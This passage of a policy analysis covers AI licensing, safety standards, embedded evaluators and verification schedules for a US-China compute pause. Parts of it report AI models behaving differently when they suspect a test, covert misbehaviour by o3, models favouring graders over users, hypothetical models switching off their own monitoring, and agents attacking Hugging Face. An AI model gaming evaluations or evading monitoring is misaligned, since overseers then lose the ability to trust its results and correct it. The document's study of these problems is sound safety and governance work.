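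Regulators also lose staff to the companies they inspect. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG began hiring employees of the audit board that inspected it, and some of them gave KPMG confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Higher salaries and a ban on moving directly to a licensed company would make this less likely. An AI regulator would need both measures more than the audit board did, because AI companies pay so well.

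Politicians could also misuse licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines an administration that secretly gives one party early access to the best models before an election, or that delays one company's release while allowing a rival the president has invested in to proceed with its own. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, expects whichever administration inherits any regulatory choke point to use it for political power. It would prefer that companies voluntarily show new models to CAISI a few weeks before release.

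Voluntary sharing would not be enough after a pause, because a single company that refused could restart the race. Other safeguards could limit abuse. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure of any restriction, court review, and a way for Congress to overrule the president. Amodei's June proposal would let the government block a model only for the four risks it lists, so a refusal based on a chatbot's political opinions would be unlawful. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the rules. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei thinks states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. This would limit the damage if the federal regulator became too friendly to the industry.

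### Military models

Armed forces are usually exempt from civilian licensing. The EU AI Act excludes military and national security uses, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't license the Navy's reactors. An exemption would be particularly harmful after a compute pause, because companies could continue forbidden work under a defence contract and other governments would assume they were. It would also recreate the problem Buterin wanted his approval chip to prevent.

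*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* argues that AI for military use has no equivalent of the safety reviews and independent tests that new weapons must pass. The Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI into military and intelligence work. Supporters of exempting military AI from licensing can reply that a civilian regulator would learn military secrets and might block something the country needed in a war.

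The pathogen rules, which cover military as well as civilian laboratories, show that civilian oversight of the military is possible. In July 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian health agency, ordered the US Army's main biodefence laboratory to stop work on dangerous organisms because of problems with how it decontaminated waste water. The laboratory didn't return to full operation until the following spring. An AI law could similarly hold military developers to the same training limits as civilian ones, but with a separate set of cleared assessors. The chips that military developers used would still have to appear in the register, at least in the version that the other government's inspectors could check.

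### Rules that go out of date

Amodei argues that detailed rules written by legislators in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks. The EU AI Act has already had this problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act's definition of a serious incident was designed for AI systems in use and fits frontier models badly. A security breach at a developer might not count if it caused no physical damage. The Commission has had to say in guidelines that it considers serious breaches covered.

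A law that relies on a technical measure can become outdated even faster. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it for limits. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable.

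Legislators can put the general duty in the statute and let the regulator change the numbers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) would also have companies report to the government quarterly on how far they have automated their own research, and report major changes within four business days. The regulator could use these reports to tell when its rules were falling behind. Short licences would also help, because the regulator could apply new criteria at each renewal instead of fighting over old approvals.

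A duty to review the rules doesn't guarantee that anyone will change them in time. The pathogen law requires officials to review their list at least every two years. Scientists identified the SARS virus in 2003, but officials didn't add it to the list until 2012. AI models change far more in nine years than viruses do, so a licensing law should probably let the regulator impose temporary limits at once and justify them afterwards.

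### Ending the emergency

Governments often keep the powers they take in an emergency. The usual remedy is an expiry clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. These clauses have a mixed record. After the 2001 attacks, Congress gave the government new surveillance powers and set 16 of the provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two until they lapsed in March 2020.

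Export controls are a less encouraging example. The main US statute on them expired in August 2001, but presidents kept the controls in place under emergency powers for 17 years, renewing the emergency annually, until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018. An expiry clause for a compute pause would therefore have to bar the president from continuing the pause under another statute.

The shutdown and the licensing system also need different expiry dates. If both powers ended on the same day, companies could switch their chips back on with no rules in place. If the ban on unlicensed training continued indefinitely but the regulator never became able to issue licences, the pause would effectively be permanent. The power to switch off chips could end after 24 months unless both houses of Congress voted to extend it, while the licensing law could last five years. A court could hear any application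 the regulator failed to decide by its deadline, so that neither side would benefit from delay.

An expiry date can also encourage companies to wait instead of cooperating, particularly if they expect the next Congress to be friendlier. American negotiators would have to match the date to the international agreement's own expiry, because if the US legal authority lapsed first, China would be bound by a pause that the United States could no longer enforce at home.

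## Safety standards, model tests and outside audits

A regulator that licenses AI models needs a test that a model can fail, because the licence is a formality if no result would lead to a refusal. If officials can refuse a licence without citing a test result, the company doesn't know what to fix and a court can't distinguish a careful decision from a political one.

Anthropic has set itself an early-warning threshold for the risks of automating AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, checked Anthropic's assessment against a large amount of the company's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July 2026 posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A threshold is too vague to use for licensing decisions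 if experts with private data can't settle whether a model has crossed it.

### From a hazard to a pass mark

The people who write a standard identify the hazard, choose what to measure, set a pass mark, and describe the method in enough detail for two laboratories to get the same result. A public body then accredits the testers by checking that they are competent to run the test. Someone also has to revise the standard as evidence comes in.

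| Step | Frontal crash test for cars in the United States | Test of whether a model helps people make dangerous viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Head injury in a collision | An untrained person grows a dangerous virus with the model's help |
| Measurement | A score from sensors in a dummy's head | How many more novices succeed with the model than without it |
| Pass mark | A score of no more than 700 | Not agreed |
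| Method | A set speed, barrier, dummy and seat position | Number of people, time allowed, a harmless stand-in for the virus, the model's safeguards on or off |
| Tester | Carmakers certify their own cars, and the regulator buys some and repeats the test | Perhaps a laboratory that the regulator accredits |
| Revision | New dummies and limits as evidence accumulates | A repeat whenever models gain new tools or abilities |

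The measurement in the right-hand column is possible today, but slow. Suppose 10 percent of novices complete the laboratory task using only the internet, and the regulator wants an 80 percent chance of noticing if a model raises that to 20 percent. With the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms, the number of people needed in each group is about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

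A trial that recruits nearly 400 people and gives each of them laboratory time would take months and cover only one model and one hazard. A pause is long enough for several such trials, but a regulator couldn't run one for every licence application. It would need a quicker test, such as a set of questions for the model, and would use the trials to find out which scores on that test correspond to real danger.

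The pass mark for a safety test depends on how much extra risk is acceptable, which someone has to decide because no trial can determine it. Recent proposals mostly leave this undecided. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan under which developers would have to show that their safeguards work before going past agreed limits. The plan doesn't specify the first limit or what a developer would have to do to pass. The US standards agency, NIST, has outlined a general standard for testing AI, but it doesn't intend to prescribe methods because they are changing so quickly. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, asks for a separate appendix on the most advanced general-purpose models, since many of the practices for testing them don't apply to simpler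 AI.

### The safety case

A test usually covers one hazard. The regulator also has to judge whether all the tests, safeguards and procedures together make a project acceptable. In several dangerous industries, operators address this question with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the practice in the nuclear industry to 1965. Operators start the safety case when development begins and keep it up to date until they retire the system.

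A safety case breaks a large claim into smaller ones that someone can check. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, is assessing four such claims at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the work, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the claims, which in plainer words are:

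1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's own staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned its way towards subversion, someone could detect that reasoning.

Each of these claims could turn out to be false. For example, a single record of a model switching off its own monitoring would disprove the third. The claims also depend on each other. If the fourth is false, a clean record on the second and third means much less, because a model might have concealed what it was doing.

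OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed. AI researchers have much less evidence to rely on than aircraft engineers, who can usually test parts separately and know how they fit together.

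A safety case can fail badly even for aircraft. In September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had spent about four years preparing a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, with an independent adviser involved. The official inquiry found that the engineers had treated the work as paperwork because everyone assumed that a plane with more than 30 years of service must be safe. They had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. A developer that has spent a billion dollars on a model will be under at least as much pressure to conclude that it is safe, so a regulator should pay some assessors whose only job is to look for flaws in the safety argument.

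### Two research pauses that produced rules

Biologists and governments have twice stopped a line of research to write rules for it. They took 23 months the first time and 38 months the second.

By the early 1970s, biologists could cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but researchers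 generally complied.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California for four days in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments would need little more than ordinary good practice, while riskier ones would need sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments would stay off limits. The organisers rewrote their statement overnight before the last session, and nearly everyone approved it.

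An advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, met the day after Asilomar to start turning the statement into rules. This took another 16 months. The committee tightened one draft after critics found it too lenient, and the NIH director held a public hearing before issuing the guidelines in June 1976. Some scientists at Asilomar had expected to breed the weakened bacteria within weeks, but it took a laboratory in Alabama more than a year. Experiments that depended on those bacteria had to wait even though the rules were ready.

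The NIH had very little evidence about the actual danger when it wrote the guidelines, so it set strict rules by educated guess. An important experiment, which tested whether bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse virus could infect mice, produced results only in the late 1970s. The results were reassuring, and the NIH relaxed the guidelines considerably from 1979 as it learned more.

The second pause followed experiments in 2011 in which two laboratories altered H5N1 bird flu until it could spread through the air between ferrets. In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House halted federal funding for experiments likely to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread among mammals. The halt stopped 21 projects, and the NIH later let ten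 of them continue.

Officials asked a national advisory board to recommend a policy and hired a consultancy, which wrote more than 1,000 pages analyzing the risks and benefits. The board took 19 months and gave its advice in May 2016. The White House issued general guidance in January 2017, days before a change of president, and the health department adopted its own rules that December, 19 months after the board's advice. The rules require a committee to review certain projects before the department funds them and to consider whether the benefits justify the risks, but they don't define how much risk is acceptable. By 2021 the committee had reviewed three projects.

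The scientists at Asilomar in 1975 asked how to do the research safely, deliberately leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, while the officials of 2014 had to decide whether some experiments should happen at all. Virologists disagreed fundamentally about that, and more data on laboratory accidents could not have settled it. The biologists in 1975 wanted to get back to work, and one agency funded much of that work. The 2014 pause affected so few projects that hardly anyone outside virology pressed to end it, and the decision passed through several parts of the government.

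Like the first case, a compute pause would create enormous pressure to finish the rules, because it would switch off most of an industry. The disagreement over AI is closer to the second case, since some people want to know how to build more capable systems safely and others think nobody should build them yet. Governments that want standards within two years would probably have to separate those questions, letting technical committees work on testing while politicians argue about the rest.

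Private companies had no legal duty to follow the 1976 guidelines, though most did. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments that summer, partly because its residents had played no part in writing the rules. The virus policy did not last as long. The government announced a broader replacement in 2024, but in May 2025, the day before the replacement was due to take effect, a new president ordered officials to replace it too.

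### How quickly AI standards have moved

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and leaves the details to a code of practice. Work on the code began in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants. A group of 13 independent experts led the drafting and published drafts in November, December and March. The final code was published on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months after work began, ten weeks after the Act's deadline and about three weeks before developers' duties took effect.

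Most of the leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, and it generally calls for outside evaluators to test the riskiest models. The code was quick to write partly because it lets each developer set its own criteria for acceptable risk. The EU's AI Office can question those criteria, but the code sets no common threshold that every developer's models must meet.

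The Act's technical standards have taken much longer. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards by April 2025 for AI used in areas such as hiring and credit. The standards were still unfinished in October 2025, when the organisations adopted special measures meant to make the main ones available by the end of 2026. Their committees work by consensus among national delegations, with public consultations and votes, and had to begin while legislators were still changing the Act.

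Governments' own testing institutes have also moved slowly. Nine countries and the EU set up a network of them in November 2024. That network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) for outside evaluators 20 months later, in July 2026. The institutes were doing other work in the meantime, but the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls the document the network's first guidance on best practice. China doesn't belong to the network, so the United States and China would have to agree on testing methods somewhere else.

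| Measure | Political decision | Legal mandate | First operation | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA guidelines | July 1974 | June 1976, as a condition of NIH funding (23 months) | June 1976 (23 months) | Not reached in law; companies complied voluntarily |
| Virus research policy | October 2014 | December 2017 (38 months) | 2018 (about 4 years) | Never extended beyond research the health department funded |
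| EU code of practice | December 2023, agreement on the AI Act | August 2024 (8 months) | August 2025 (20 months) | August 2027, when older models must comply (44 months) |
| EU technical standards | May 2023 | August 2024 (15 months) | End of 2026 as a target (43 months) | As late as December 2027 under the proposed delay (55 months) |
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | September 2026 | None | October 2026 (1 month) | Not applicable to one company |

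These dates suggest that governments could write a code of practice in the first year of a pause, particularly if they started from the European one. A full set of technical standards would probably take longer than two years if ordinary committees wrote it. A smaller group working full time could be faster, but its standards would have less of the broad agreement that makes companies and foreign governments accept them.

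### Outsiders with a desk in the building

Evaluators can begin work before the standards are finished. Amodei describes embedded evaluators as a team of outsiders with continuing, employee-like access. They check that a company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. He calls this the key step for making any commitment to pace AI verifiable, and compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

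On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term President Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

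1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other layers and receives their reports.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The four layers would still be a convenient outline for a law. Illinois has already written part of the third layer into law by requiring annual audits from 2028.

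Anthropic has gone furthest in putting the third layer into practice. Under the commitment Amodei made on 12 September, outside evaluators were to have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and to publish without its editorial control (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six members, with company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

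METR published its first results under this arrangement on 5 November, less than eight weeks after the promise. It had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, so a regulator's new team would need longer. This was still much faster than any of the standards, because two organisations only had to agree on a contract.

The contract leaves one large problem, which is that evaluators with closer access learn more but can share less of what they learn. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can remove confidential information from the reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For an earlier report, *Review of the "Misalignment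 in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under terms that let Anthropic block publication altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report.

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that the use of AI in research caused most of the increase. A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the evidence redacted from the report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report because the redacted details could help other developers speed up. White accepted that withholding them makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

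A licensing law could deal with much of this by giving the regulator the right to see the complete version, under secrecy rules like those that bind weapons inspectors. The regulator could then use all the evidence when deciding whether to refuse a licence, though the public would still see only part of it.

OpenAI's programme is narrower, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks with a handful of models. They can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides, and they can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce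 takes no payment for the work and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Assessors learn a lot from talking to staff, who know where the problems are. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team of six has four months at OpenAI. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz also quotes a condition that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say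 so.

OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum has made at least a start with AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions evaluators should work under, which Transluce will use to document its own working conditions. Early in a pause, a regulator could adopt a similar standard and include rules on points that companies now negotiate one by one, such as who chooses the staff, what they may read and who can delay publication. Even limited access can be useful, since METR's three-week review of OpenAI's internal monitoring led the company to make changes.

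### The objection to self-policing

Karpf thinks the comparison with banks leaves out the most important part, which is that the government requires bank supervision and backs it with the threat of very large fines. Without that, he argues, the industry captures its monitors. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000, which gave the firm a strong reason not to upset its client.

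Karpf also cites SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't take back. The point about authority is hard to dispute while the arrangement is voluntary. Money is less of a constraint than it was, because METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. At $400,000 a person, this would pay for about 177 person-years of work before any other costs. It would not pay for teams of six at every frontier company for long, and the funders could also influence the evaluators.

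Supporters reply that embedded outsiders can check whether a company follows its own safety policy, which the public otherwise has to take on trust. A company that lies then risks being contradicted by someone who has seen the evidence. METR's November reports support this to some extent, because METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic's models had already crossed a threshold and disclosed how much evidence the company had withheld, and Anthropic tolerated both. Nobody yet knows what would happen if an embedded team found something that ought to stop a product worth billions of dollars.

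Karpf is right about enforcement, and his argument supports governing the evaluators by law. During a pause, a legislature could require every licensed developer to admit evaluators chosen by the regulator. The evaluators could be paid from an industry levy, like the one that funds the US audit regulator. OpenAI's rules for its assessors already include disclosure of conflicts of interest and a cooling-off period, and a law could make both uniform across developers.

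The law should also limit how long a company can delay publication of problems that assessors find. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it would be harmful if a company could use it to withhold a finding until after a model's release. The regulator should therefore hear of every serious finding immediately.

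### What the tests can't show yet

Evaluators with full access and good salaries would still lack some of the methods they need. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent at best. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model trustworthy or only taught it to do well on those tests. The companies' safety claims are also too general to verify or disprove.

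Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, thinks the science is not yet advanced enough to support the auditing people are discussing. In Cotra's view, outside teams should first produce much more evidence about how models behave and which safeguards work, and publish as much of it as they can. Companies could then copy each other's methods, independent scientists could join the debate, and everyone could judge whether the evaluators were any good. A standard could follow. This approach implies spending the first months of a pause on investigation and setting pass marks later, an uncomfortable delay when the pause lasts only one or two years.

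Any kind of testing can miss rare failures. If a model passes all of 3,000 independent tests, testers can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 attempts. Such a model could still fail about 10,000 times a day if it handled ten million daily tasks. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, and there is now good evidence against that assumption.

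In September 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had raised the possibility that it was being tested in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed internal patterns that seemed to represent this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. The same month, Apollo and OpenAI described training that cut covert misbehaviour by the model o3 from 13 percent of test cases to 0.4 percent. But the trained models also reasoned more often about being tested, and the researchers found that this reasoning made them behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model does not suspect it is being tested.

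Later joint work listed by Apollo Research again found that awareness of evaluation and oversight changes how models behave. Another of Apollo's studies found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for. This makes the problem worse for a regulator, because a published pass mark gives developers a target, and a model trained towards it may learn to satisfy the examiner.

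One of the better arguments for embedding evaluators in AI companies is that they can study records of ordinary use, which a model is less likely to have treated as a test. METR plans to search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that existing monitors missed, and Apollo will look for subversion during internal use. Both need access that an outside laboratory with a copy of the finished model would not have. However, a deep pause would stop most ordinary use, so companies should have to preserve their logs before the chips are switched off.

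Tests of ability are more mature than tests of intentions, but a model can do poorly because the examiners used the wrong instructions or tools. A test can show that a model is able to break into a computer, but it can't rule this out, because a model that fails may succeed a month later with better software around it. UK AISI reported that members of the international network were still raising open questions about how to evaluate AI agents when they finished their guidance.

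| Task | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|
| Checking that a company followed its own safety procedures | Staff and access |
| Checking whether monitors catch misbehaviour that testers plant | Staff and access |
| Searching training and usage records for incidents | Staff, access and some computing power |
| Measuring whether a model helps novices with dangerous work | Staff, volunteers, laboratories and several months |
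| Showing that a model cannot do something dangerous | Staff and access, plus better ways to bring out hidden abilities |
| Showing that a model that passes its tests will behave well elsewhere | Scientific progress |
| Predicting a model's dangerous abilities before training | Scientific progress |
| Estimating the chance of losing control of a model | Scientific progress |

Governments can buy most of what is needed for the measures in the upper rows, although experienced evaluators are scarce and would take time to train. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) suggests using outsiders to confirm a developer's findings and to add expertise it lacks. They could realistically do this in the first year. More money would also help with the measures in the last three rows, but nobody can guarantee results before the pause ends.

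Without those results, a regulator could still do what the NIH did in 1976. It could set strict provisional limits on things it can measure, such as the size of a training run or the systems a model may reach without human approval, and state what evidence would justify relaxing them. The biologists' evidence turned out to be reassuring, but the evidence on AI might not be. Regulators would need to be able to tighten an AI standard as quickly as they could relax it, because the companies it covers will have resumed spending based on the first version.

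## Fitting the measures into 12 to 24 months

A regulator with provisional limits could open on time, but it can't safely approve a training run until inspectors can confirm what the chips are doing, and inspectors can't put monitoring devices on chips that nobody has found. The length of pause that governments need therefore depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen in order, and hiring more people for other steps won't shorten the pause.

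### What has to come first

| Work | What has to exist first | Earliest sensible start |
|---|---|---|
| Law to switch off chips and demand records | Nothing | Before the pause |
| National register of chips | That law | Before the pause |
| Training of inspectors | Draft procedures | Before the pause |
| Safety standards and tests | Nothing, though testers need some compute | Before the pause |
| Device design | A rough idea of what both sides want to measure | Before the pause |
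| Security review of devices by both sides | A stable design and consent to share it | As soon as both governments consent |
| Inspections of the other country's sites | An agreement, declarations and terms of access | First weeks |
| Installation of devices | Reviewed devices and a register of sites | Second half |
| Licence decisions | A statute, standards and trained testers | Last six months |

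A government can do most of the work in the upper rows on its own, but it needs the other side's consent for the security review and for carrying out inspections or installing devices on foreign soil.

Licensing also requires a long series of steps. If a drafting group starts a code of practice on the first day and takes a little over nine months, as the European group did, and the regulator then needs 24 weeks to work through 40 applications, it will finish in about month 15. A one-year pause would end with most companies still waiting. The regulator could avoid this by adopting the European code, but that code has no pass marks, so the regulator would have to add them.

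Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws on the history of nuclear verification and recommends preparing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. Panda also proposes an exchange between verification experts. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It notes that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

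Preparation might also make an agreement more likely, because Scher and Thiergart think effective ways to verify a deal could help bring one about, as has happened before. But they warn that many of the methods suit the way developers train language models today, so early work may need revision. Shih, Song and colleagues caution in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing.

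### A worked schedule

Suppose engineers need six months to design a monitoring device, both countries need six months to review its security, and manufacture and installation take six months each. If design starts on the first day of the pause and each step begins as soon as the previous one ends, installation finishes in month 24. A two-year pause then leaves no room for delay, and a one-year pause ends just as the reviewers approve the design, before manufacture begins.

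If engineers need three months to fix a flaw and reviewers need three more to check the redesign, the devices won't be ready until month 30.

Some stages can safely overlap. Reviewers could start halfway through the design work, on the parts that have stopped changing, and technicians could start installing devices a month after production begins. Manufacture should wait until the review is over. The review would then run from month 3 to month 9, manufacture from month 9 to month 15, and installation from month 10 to month 16.

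| Plan | Devices installed | After one redesign | 12-month pause | 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in sequence from the first day | Month 24 | Month 30 | Fails | No slack |
| Safe overlaps from the first day | Month 16 | Month 22 | Fails | 8 months of slack |
| Design ready before the pause, safe overlaps | Month 13 | Month 19 | Fails by a month | 11 months of slack |
| Design and review complete before the pause, safe overlaps | Month 7 | Month 7, as the redesign comes earlier | 5 months of slack | 17 months of slack |

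A two-year pause is workable if the steps overlap, but a one-year pause is workable only with preparation beforehand. That preparation has to include the security review, so American and Chinese experts would have to study each other's designs while their governments were still competing. This is awkward, but it requires much less of either government than a pause does.

The six-month length of each step is a round number used for illustration. Six months is plausible for power sensors and network monitors, but too short for secure modules that classify a chip's work. Scher and Thiergart expect those modules to take two to five years to develop.

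AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues against waiting for devices. Inspectors would work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres, question them about their work and examine the hardware by hand. Combined with digital records, these inspections could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. The drawback is that owners would have to let inspectors see far more than a finished device would reveal.

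Inspectors and simple devices could enforce the pause while engineers build better devices. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers stopgaps such as bandwidth limits and regular wiping of the chips' memory. Governments might need around a year to introduce them, and developers might need at least another year to find algorithms that work around them. Engineers would therefore have about two years to produce something more robust. These are guesses, and they assume that AI isn't already speeding up research. If AI systems can already invent new algorithms quickly when an agreement begins, engineers could lose the second year.

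### Gan's model of a pause

A longer pause gives countries more time to build governance measures, but also more time to cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, examines how long two rival countries would have good reason to keep to a pause.

One country leads the other by six months. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which is called diffusion. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first but fades as the gap closes, so if the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six.

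In Gan's model, both countries agree to stop making their AI more capable during the pause but continue safety research. Either can secretly break the agreement. Gan values each outcome by combining the chance of survival, control over AI, and the drawbacks of development or delay. Gan sets the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both race.

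| Outcome for one country | Symbol | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and the other doesn't respond | T | 3.2 |
| Both pause | C | 2.5 |
| Both race | R | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | S | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. If the other pauses, advancing yields 3.2 instead of 2.5, and if the other advances, it yields 1.0 instead of 0.6. So both advance, and each gets 1.0. If both paused, each would get 1.5 more: 0.9 from lower risk and 0.6 from lower development costs.

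Monitoring can change the choice. Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would detect a secret advance, and *w* the number of months the other country has to detect the advance and respond before losing its position. The chance that the cheater escapes detection for that long is e^(−mw). If the other country detects the advance in time, it restarts its own programme and both race. This threat is believable because the other country gains more from racing (1.0) than from standing still (0.6).

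A country therefore keeps to the agreement if:

C ≥ T × e^(−mw) + R × (1 − e^(−mw))

Rearranging this gives the least monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable:

m ≥ ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w

There is also a most that each country will pay. If a unit of monitoring costs η, a country accepts the deal only when ηm is no more than C − R, its gain from pausing together. Cooperation is possible when both conditions hold for both countries:

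ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w ≤ m ≤ (C − R) ÷ η

In the example, the logarithm is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. Gan sets η at 27, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556 detections a month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives 6.89 months, the shortest response time at which the agreement is worth keeping.

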